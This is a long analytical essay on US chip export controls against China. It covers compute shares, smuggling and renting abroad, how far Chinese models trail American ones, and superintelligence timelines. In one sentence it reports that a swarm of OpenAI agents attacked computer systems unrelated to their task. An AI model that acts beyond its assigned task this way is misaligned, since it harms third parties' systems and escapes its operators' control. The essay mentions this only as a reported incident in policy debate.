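Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he explained that the United States had used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

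The supercomputer limits of the 1990s were a sliding scale in this sense, since other countries could buy better computers every few years while the United States stayed ahead. By contrast, the main licensing threshold for AI chips has stayed at 4,800 since 2022. Each time Nvidia releases a faster chip, the gap widens between that chip and the best one China can buy without a licence, even if BIS does nothing.

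Sullivan also praised the sanctions on Russia, which he said had shown that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and over time degrade its battlefield capabilities. Weakening a rival and staying ahead of one are different goals, but "as large of a lead as possible" covers both, because slowing the rival also widens the lead. In the speech he was talking about a lead in chips, but he later told The Wire China that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, would confer "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender.

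An official who aims to stay two generations ahead of China can check whether that gap exists and, if it does, approve the sale of an older chip. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, any sale that helps China at all makes the lead a little smaller. The official's only reason to stop adding restrictions is then their drawbacks, and the aim provides no way to weigh those against the benefits.

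In practice, officials settled how far the controls should go by arguing within the government. The Wire China reports that Biden told his staff to keep the controls "surgical" but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China generally. In 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and three other agencies refused. Under a sliding scale, the two sides could have argued about how many generations behind the A800 was. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". After leaving office, Sullivan himself wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success".

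The January 2026 rule on the H200 partly returned to the sliding scale, since it allowed the sale of an older chip and aimed only to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

### The argument in premises

Sullivan never set the argument out formally, but as a security policy it needs four premises:

1. More compute produces more capable models.
2. The controls leave China with much less compute than it would otherwise have.
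3. A lead in model capability makes the United States safer.
4. The lead lasts long enough for the United States to use it.

If the first two premises are only partly true, the controls still produce a lead, but a smaller one. The last premise has to be closer to fully true, because a lead that ends before anyone can act on it is worth very little.

### Compute, capability and DeepSeek

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model with the top score has come from the United States, which also has by far the most compute. On its own, this is weak evidence that compute explains the American lead, because American laboratories also have more money. Better evidence comes from Chinese executives, who know what is holding their companies back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that "money has never been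 the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. Wang called the shortage of chips Tencent's most severe problem.

DeepSeek is also the main example for critics of the controls. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a tiny cluster by American standards. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gave V3 a combined score of 94.1 on a set of tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January 2025, a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. An American company had reached the same level only 130 days earlier. The critics concluded that either compute mattered less than Washington believed or the controls had failed.

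Defenders have a good answer to the second charge. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until autumn 2023. V3 therefore shows what a company could do with chips that a badly drawn rule had let through, but it is little evidence of what a company could do without them. GPT-4o was also seven months old when DeepSeek nearly matched it, and repeating a known result usually costs less than achieving it first.

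The objection that compute matters less than people think is harder to answer. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 148 in January 2026. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 and scored 147. Moonshot therefore got a slightly better result with about 1/86 of the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and both figures leave out the experiments a laboratory runs before the final training. Moonshot also had six more months to learn from other people's methods, and perhaps from American models' answers. Still, the compute figures would have to be very wrong to account for an 86-fold difference.

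Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expected American laboratories' extra compute to widen their lead over open-weight models from mid-2025. 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, a summary of his predictions, quotes him as finding it "surprising" that the lead did not widen. He adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar test scores, so tests may miss some of the benefit of compute. In the original post, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he treats the long-term gap as more a question of economics than of ability.

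More compute helps any given laboratory at any given time, as the improvement in Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests, but the ratio of two companies' compute is a poor guide to which one will have the better model.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of each country's share of AI computing power depend on what researchers count. Epoch AI added up the performance of the large clusters of AI chips it knew about in May 2025 and found about three-quarters of the total in the United States and 15 percent in China. It counted each cluster toward the country where it is located, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not count toward China's share.

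Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives a more recent figure for China of about 11 percent, taken from Epoch AI's database of chip owners. The figure is a share of electrical power, in gigawatts, so it counts an inefficient chip the same as an efficient one that uses as much electricity. China's share of computing power is therefore probably lower, unless the database misses many of its chips. Using similar ownership data, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

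If the American share is still about three-quarters, the United States has five to seven times as much compute as China. Both figures probably understate what Chinese companies can use, because many of their chips are smuggled or rented.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain, has published the largest estimate of smuggling. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling.

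The estimate starts from the observation that factories ship more AI chips than data centres outside China appear to have installed. SemiAnalysis supports the estimate with customs records, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is going next. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

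The prices are stronger evidence. Servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only servers full of AI chips cost that much. They value the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if every server held eight. Even at 2 kilowatts each, those chips would draw less than half a gigawatt. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must come from earlier years or other routes, such as re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. Much of the evidence for the rest is private, so outsiders can confirm large-scale smuggling more easily than they can confirm the total.

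Other researchers find the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending $0.6 billion. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used trade data and company records and also found restricted chips passing through Southeast Asia.

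Renting chips abroad is at least as important as smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, puts the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. He estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

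The forecast for 2027 predates BIS's November rule on remote access and now looks too high. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also note that a Chinese company can still build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad.

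If Grunewald is right, the controls have so far denied China much less than the official rules suggest. But his estimate also means better enforcement could remove a large part of China's compute, which would not be true if Chinese factories had made most of the chips.

### Allen's comparison with a China free to buy

Allen thinks critics should compare the number of chips China has with the number it would have had without the controls. China may still have plenty. But if the Biden administration had not blocked exports, he told the Senate, it is "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips.

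Allen draws partly on what happened to Huawei. In 2019 the company released an AI chip made in Taiwan with a process that Nvidia did not use for its own AI chips until 2020. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese manufacturer, and Huawei could not meet the demand from Chinese government offices that had orders to stop using foreign technology. Allen also mentions electric cars and solar cells. The United States did not restrict exports of solar-cell equipment, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines that make them. He argues that selling freely to China does not guarantee keeping a lead, though he doesn't claim that controls would have prevented China's dominance in solar cells.

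A million chips at Allen's prices of $25,000 to $60,000 each would cost $25 billion to $60 billion, not including buildings. Allen expected five American companies to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, but he gives no budget for any Chinese company that might have built such a cluster, so his evidence better supports the claim that one was possible than that it was likely.

The Wire China reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, although sales to China almost tripled. If China had kept its 2022 share and Nvidia's total revenue had stayed the same, Chinese customers would have spent about 60 percent more in 2024. Some of the fall would have happened without export controls, because American companies were buying so heavily. But the chips China did buy were weaker than those Americans could get. The smuggling also supports Allen's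 case, since companies that go to such trouble to get banned chips would presumably have bought more of them legally.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by taking a Chinese model and finding when an American one first did as well. Epoch AI used this method and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

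The most careful government test gives a similar result. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from exam statistics that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability, and scores all the models on one scale. A 200-point lead on this scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds on any given task were about twelve times as good.

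CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. V4 solved 97 percent of the problems in one public mathematics contest, and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's figure is more believable because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls.

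*How far behind are open models?* reports the same difference for open-weight models in general. Across 17 tests, they are eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how the model will do on new work.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, used a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights were published. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it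 was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. Measured at that date, the gap was 52 days.

| Comparison | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Index of many tests |
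| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months | Nine sets of tasks, some unpublished |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 (DeepSeek's own results) | 2 months | Tests chosen by the developer |
| Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | Index of many tests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November and December 2026 (Raschka) | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later | Date a closed model first reached the same score |

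How researchers count the months between models matters almost as much as which tests they use. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains that a researcher can count back to the American model just above, to the one just below, or to a smooth line through all the American scores. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, falls between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its lag is eight months when counted from GPT-5 and five months when counted from Gemini 3 Pro.

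Using a smooth trend line also raises the estimated lag of open-weight models from four months to about seven. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026, and according to Epoch AI, the best score is rising by 14 points a year.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret because a small difference in scores can take a few weeks or a long time to close, depending on how fast progress is. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), for example, reports a 2.7 percent difference between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index.

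### From a compute ratio to a delay

A simple formula shows how long a shortage of compute ought to delay a rival. Suppose the leader's largest training runs use g times as much compute each year, and the rival's runs grow just as fast but are always R times smaller. The rival then reaches the leader's present level once its own runs have grown by a factor of R. If this takes d years, g^d = R, and so

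d = ln R / ln g.

A current figure for g is 3.3, the factor by which the world's total AI compute has grown each year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Training runs can grow faster than the total if leading laboratories take a rising share of the chips, so the table also gives the delay for g = 5. The ratio of 5 comes from the national shares of May 2025, the ratio of 7 from the later figure for China, and the ratio of 25 from comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's. The last column also assumes that each year better methods triple what a unit of compute can achieve, and that both countries learn them at once.

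| Compute ratio R | Delay if g = 3.3 | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 3.3 and methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 7 | 20 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 25 | 32 months | 24 months | 17 months |

With g at 3.3, the formula predicts a delay of 16 to 20 months, at least twice the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI measured. By the same formula, a seven-month gap corresponds to a compute ratio of only 2.

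Shared methods could explain much of the difference. The formula multiplies g by the annual improvement in methods, and the assumed threefold improvement is enough to reduce the delay from 16 months to 8. Distillation shortens it further.

National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual laboratories. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers probably use less than half of all AI compute. If the best American laboratory had a tenth of its country's compute and the best Chinese one had a fifth, a national ratio of 5 would shrink to 2.5 between the laboratories, and the predicted delay would be nine months. Rented and smuggled chips reduce the ratio further. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so renting a million of them could raise China's share by up to 6 percentage points. The true figure is lower because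 the total has since grown.

The measured gap may also understate the real lead because the comparison covers only public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos Preview.

The formula also suggests that a given compute ratio produces a longer lead when progress slows. If training compute only doubled each year, a fivefold advantage would amount to a lead of 28 months. Epoch AI thinks such a slowdown is possible within a few years, once the top laboratories use so much of the world's compute that their share can no longer rise and their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

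### What a lead of a few months is worth

The Mythos episode is the best evidence that a lead in model capability improves security, because defenders could use the model before any rival was known to have a similar one. The model's hacking ability came from general improvements, so a policy aimed only at hacking models might have missed it, whereas a lead in general capability included it.

A lead in models does not by itself make a country more secure, though. An army gains little from a better model until it puts the model into use, and by then its rival may have one as good. Pursuing the lead has also provoked China. The Wire China describes a cycle of retaliation after October 2022 in which China restricted American access to a growing list of critical minerals and rare earths. Weapons as well as consumer goods depend on these materials, so the restrictions reduce whatever security the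 controls provide.

When models improve quickly, even a short lead can give a country much more capable AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. They report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one eight months ahead, nearly five times as long.

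Whether a country has time to use its lead in AI depends on the task. If Chinese models are eight months behind, as CAISI found for DeepSeek, the lead is longer than Anthropic's 135-day limit for publishing software flaws, and most of the flaws could be repaired before a Chinese model found them. If they are 93 days behind, as Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro, many of the flaws would not be repaired in time. A defence ministry that takes several years to buy and test a new system would not finish before the lead ran out on either estimate.

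Supporters of the controls can reply that China keeps advancing without catching up. According to Epoch AI's figures, it has been roughly eight months behind since 2023. A permanent lead of a few months is most valuable if some months matter far more than others, for instance because AI begins to build its own successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats that possibility as central to the current debate over the controls.

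## Whether the threat depends on superintelligence arriving soon

Many supporters of the chip controls expect that the first country to have some advanced form of AI would gain a lasting advantage over all the others. If such AI arrives within a few years, a lead of seven or eight months could matter enormously. If it arrives much later, or never, the same lead is closer to an ordinary commercial advantage, and the controls need another justification.

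Writers on the subject use two terms for AI of this kind, *superintelligence* and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, define superintelligence as AI that "far outpaces humans" and can improve itself. Their article for Foreign Affairs also appears as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, uses the word for models that substantially surpass people in all cognitive tasks. Both definitions are much narrower than the one in BIS's November 2026 rule, where "Super Intelligence" covers AI in general. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains the controls entirely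 in terms of AGI but does not define it.

### How a short lead could become a lasting one

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a short version of the argument in a January 2025 essay quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025). He argued that if China could get millions of chips, both countries would have extremely capable AI, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time. He thought this temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI.

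Suppose the leader is eight months ahead when its models become good enough to double the speed of its research. The rival works at the old speed for another eight months before its own models are as good. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken sixteen months at the old speed. From that point both work at double speed, so the leader stays eight months ahead, but those eight months now represent twice as much progress as before.

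In this example the rival never falls further behind in time. It would do so only if it got less of a speed-up from equally good models, which a shortage of chips could cause. A country with fewer chips can run fewer automated researchers and has less compute left for their experiments. Sullivan and Feldman report the view that self-improvement could eventually make catching up impossible, but they treat this as an extreme case.

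A lead could also last if the leader used it to stop everyone else. Sullivan and Feldman write that if Washington reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide "whether to take steps to prevent others from reaching the same capability", but they do not describe the steps. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* complains that American policy came to be based on the fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". That complaint is largely fair. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). But a nuclear weapon is dangerous on delivery, whereas the buyer of a chip still has to train a model and put it to military use before its opponents can counter it.

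Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that the race has a finish line. It argues that AI improves continuously in many directions and that competitors copy each advance. Its example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only four years. The United States did not use those years to prevent a Soviet bomb, so the example counts against the assumption that a country with a decisive technology will make its advantage permanent. The example is less reassuring about AI that speeds up its own development, because nuclear weapons could not do that.

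### The Brookings case for looser controls

Two months after President Trump said he would allow H200 sales, Brookings published a commentary that took the superintelligence argument seriously and drew the opposite conclusion from its supporters. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) rests on four premises:

1. The strictest controls make sense if superintelligence is near and needs top chips that only the United States has, because a delay of a few years would then let American companies get there first.
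2. Superintelligence is not near, because progress has levelled off. Adding parameters, data and compute "seems to have hit a wall", and future gains will come from useful applications.
3. The controls achieve little, since Chinese companies have built highly capable models anyway.
4. The controls are costly, because they shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

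The first premise deserves more credit than critics of the controls usually give it. It leaves open the possibility that a near-total blockade might have been right, and so makes the policy depend on a fact that researchers can investigate. The commentary supports the second premise by noting that the big language models have become hard to tell apart in practice, and that some analysts now regard them as commodities that differ only in price and ease of use.

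But similar products can all improve quickly. If the best models from four companies each double in ability over a year, a customer will still find it hard to choose between them.

### Whether progress levelled off

The evidence from the rest of 2026 goes against the Brookings commentary. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the figure would have been roughly five hours in February 2026, when the commentary appeared. The tasks are mostly in software, and the models succeed at 27-hour tasks only half the time, but a fivefold increase in nine months is far from a plateau.

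The same tests also showed weaknesses. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which helps explain the rapid gains in coding and mathematics, but a computer can't check in the same way whether a research direction is promising.

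Whether AI is speeding up its own development is harder to establish, because the best evidence is inside the companies. METR's evaluators had unusually wide access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible readings.

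Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Supporters of the Brookings view can point to the absence of a runaway process. But capability had not plateaued either, and the laboratory attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment, the method Brookings thought had stopped working.

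The laboratory's position then shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will reach superhuman ability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations of the length of tasks AI can complete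 with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google measured.

Brookings was therefore wrong about the plateau, but the evidence does not show that superintelligence is near. A model can become very good at tasks whose results can be checked and remain poor at deciding which tasks are worth doing. This is close to what Sullivan and Feldman call "bounded and jagged" intelligence.

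The first premise also has a problem, because Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared six weeks after the Brookings commentary, could take over a simulated company network without being superintelligent. Someone who supports the controls because of hacking or military use can agree with the commentary about superintelligence and still reject its conclusion.

### When the critical period would be

In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, Smith and Burack (2025) wrote that the controls were meant to "prolong a U.S. advantage during a critical period of AI development". This is a useful concession, because it means that China's eventual success in making its own chips would not prove that the controls had failed. But they do not say what will happen during this period or when it will end, so readers cannot tell whether the controls need to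 hold for two years or twenty. Anthropic is more definite, and frames its case for controls around two scenarios for 2028.

According to CSIS, the United States is trying to reach AGI first while holding China back, because strategic planners think the winner will enjoy a "hundred-year dynasty". Harithas forecast that by the end of 2025 China would have 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million, not counting smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. He argued that these totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match the best American laboratory.

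By that measure China was doing well. The largest American training cluster Harithas considered had about 100,000 chips, or 2 percent of the stock he forecast for China. But he expected training a single leading model to require millions of chips by 2030, and a run on 3 million would use about two-thirds of that stock. He concluded that China could keep pace in the near term by pooling smuggled, weakened and domestic chips, but that this approach would fail in the long run.

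If Harithas is right, the controls do least to stop China from training a decisive model if AGI arrives soon, which is the scenario in which Brookings thought they made the most sense. The two accounts differ because Harithas asks whether China can complete one training run, which is a form of the threshold claim. Amodei's argument about AI that builds AI depends more on how many copies each side can run, so a chip shortage would limit China immediately.

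### A lead as time for safety work

Some people want an American lead so that developers can slow down without falling behind. They argue that AI may be dangerous to everyone, including the country that builds it, and that a developer with a close rival will skip precautions.

Amodei (2026) made this case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment, the work of making models reliably behave as intended.

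Amodei's plan to slow AI development includes chip controls because of China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore urged the American government to deny China powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling and remote access. In November, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States should seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

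The measured lead is short for this purpose. Epoch AI and CAISI found Chinese models to be seven or eight months behind, which is less than an extra year or two. One of Amodei's November proposals is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. An eight-month lead would allow two 90-day waits. Raschka estimates a lead of only 64 to 93 days over Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a single wait could use up all of that.

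These calculations may be too pessimistic, because slower American progress would slow China as well. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If distillation explains much of how China keeps up, the American lead would shrink by less than a day for each day that American companies waited.

### Racing and bargaining

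American companies also have to use the time for safety, and so far competition has discouraged this. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a few companies in "an outright race to win market share", with Anthropic in front. A national lead over China does not let any one of them slow down safely, because its nearest rival is usually another American company. Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. He proposes that governments help companies in democratic countries agree on limits. Without such limits, tighter chip controls could give American developers a longer lead and no reason to use it carefully. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while the United States was ahead supports this concern. Leading companies do sometimes give up an advantage voluntarily,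 as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview, but that delayed the sale of a model and not the development of the next one.

Critics also argue that denying China chips makes agreement with China less likely. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Bauschard fears a worse outcome than failed negotiations, because an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that it has little time left to act. He cites a warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent.

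Some supporters of the controls apply the same logic to China. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes that the United States threaten retaliation, including cyberattacks, against any rival superintelligence project, and treat AI chips "more like uranium". If China adopted the same policy, American laboratories would be its first targets.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) agree that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. But they want Washington to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual slowdown. A control can serve as leverage only if the other side can get it lifted, so this strategy needs a stated condition for selling China chips again, which an official who wants the largest possible lead can never offer.

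The evidence is inconclusive on whether controls prevent agreement. In September, while most of the controls were in force, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline is a much smaller commitment for either side than a limit on development would be.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives a reason to control chips that applies even if no one is ahead. Governments may one day want to halt dangerous AI development, and they could verify a halt only if they knew where the chips were. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so preventing the training is far easier than containing the finished model. New advanced chips are fairly easy to track at present because a small number of factories make nearly all of them.

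This argument doesn't clearly favour a ban on sales to China. Barnett is especially worried about smuggled chips, which leave no formal records, and about production spreading to more suppliers. A ban encourages smuggling and gives China a reason to build its own factories. Licensed sales to monitored data centres might serve his purpose better, if China accepted the monitoring.

### Soon or late, fast or slow

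Sullivan and Feldman recommend that officials test each policy against several possible futures. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs and whether China is racing for the lead, which gives eight combinations. For chip controls, the most important questions are when AI becomes decisive and how fast China can replace American chips with its own. In the table, "soon" and "fast" both mean within about three years.

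| | China replaces American chips slowly | China replaces American chips fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisive AI soon** | The tightest controls that officials can enforce, including on smuggling and remote access | Controls for whatever delay they still give; most effort on protecting models from theft, defending networks and seeking an agreement |
| **Decisive AI late** | A sliding scale: sell older chips, withhold the newest and the machines that make them | Loose controls: sell widely, with checks on military buyers |

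Sullivan and Feldman favour controls "to the limits of enforceability" where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. If China develops its own alternative, they think chip controls become essentially useless. The case where decisive AI arrives soon and China quickly replaces American chips is the hardest of the four to judge, because the outcome depends on which happens first. If decisive AI came in 2028 and Chinese factories caught up in 2029, the controls would have held just long enough. If the order were reversed, the United States would have given up the sales and still faced a well-equipped rival.

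People who agree on every fact about chips can still reach opposite conclusions about selling them to China if they disagree about when decisive AI will arrive. An H200 is much better than the chips Chinese factories can make in quantity. Someone who expects decisive AI by 2028 would refuse the sale for that reason, since China could not make up the loss in time. Someone who expects decades of ordinary progress would see a reason to sell, since Chinese companies will pay for the chip now but may not need it later. China's large investment in its own chips can also support either view. It can mean that the United States has a few valuable years in which to deny chips, or that denial will soon be pointless.

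Nobody has to be certain about the date to choose. Let *p* be the probability that AI becomes decisive while China is still short of chips, *B* the benefit of the controls if that happens, and *C* their cost in lost sales and influence. Leaving aside every other benefit, the controls are worthwhile if

p × B > C.

If the benefit would be ten times the cost, a probability above 10 percent is enough to justify the controls. Brookings argued that the path to superintelligence had become "a lot less clear", but the probability could still be 10 or 20 percent. To justify looser controls on this ground, Brookings would have to show that *p* is very small or that *B* is not much larger than *C*. Supporters of the controls tend to describe *B* as practically unlimited, but then any probability above zero would justify any restriction, so the formula wouldn't help anyone decide.

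Estimates of *p* can also change quickly. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of AI progress and revise the odds as it changes. An official who eased the controls in February because progress had stalled would have had good reason to reconsider by November.

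## Whether China will build its own substitutes

How long China stays short of advanced chips depends on its own factories as well as on American licences. *Substitution* means replacing restricted foreign chips with chips that Chinese companies design and make. Substitution would be full if China could make enough comparable chips from domestic parts that lifting the controls would hardly change how much compute it had. It is partial if Chinese chips can do only some of the work of the restricted chips or depend on imported parts.

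Critics of the controls often run three claims together:

- the *eventual claim*: China will one day make adequate chips of its own;
- the *speed-up claim*: the controls make that day come sooner;
- the *backfire claim*: China gains more from the earlier date than it loses while it goes without American chips.

Many supporters of the controls accept the claim that China will eventually build its own substitutes. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that China will probably eventually build an AI chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers, but he still wants tighter controls.

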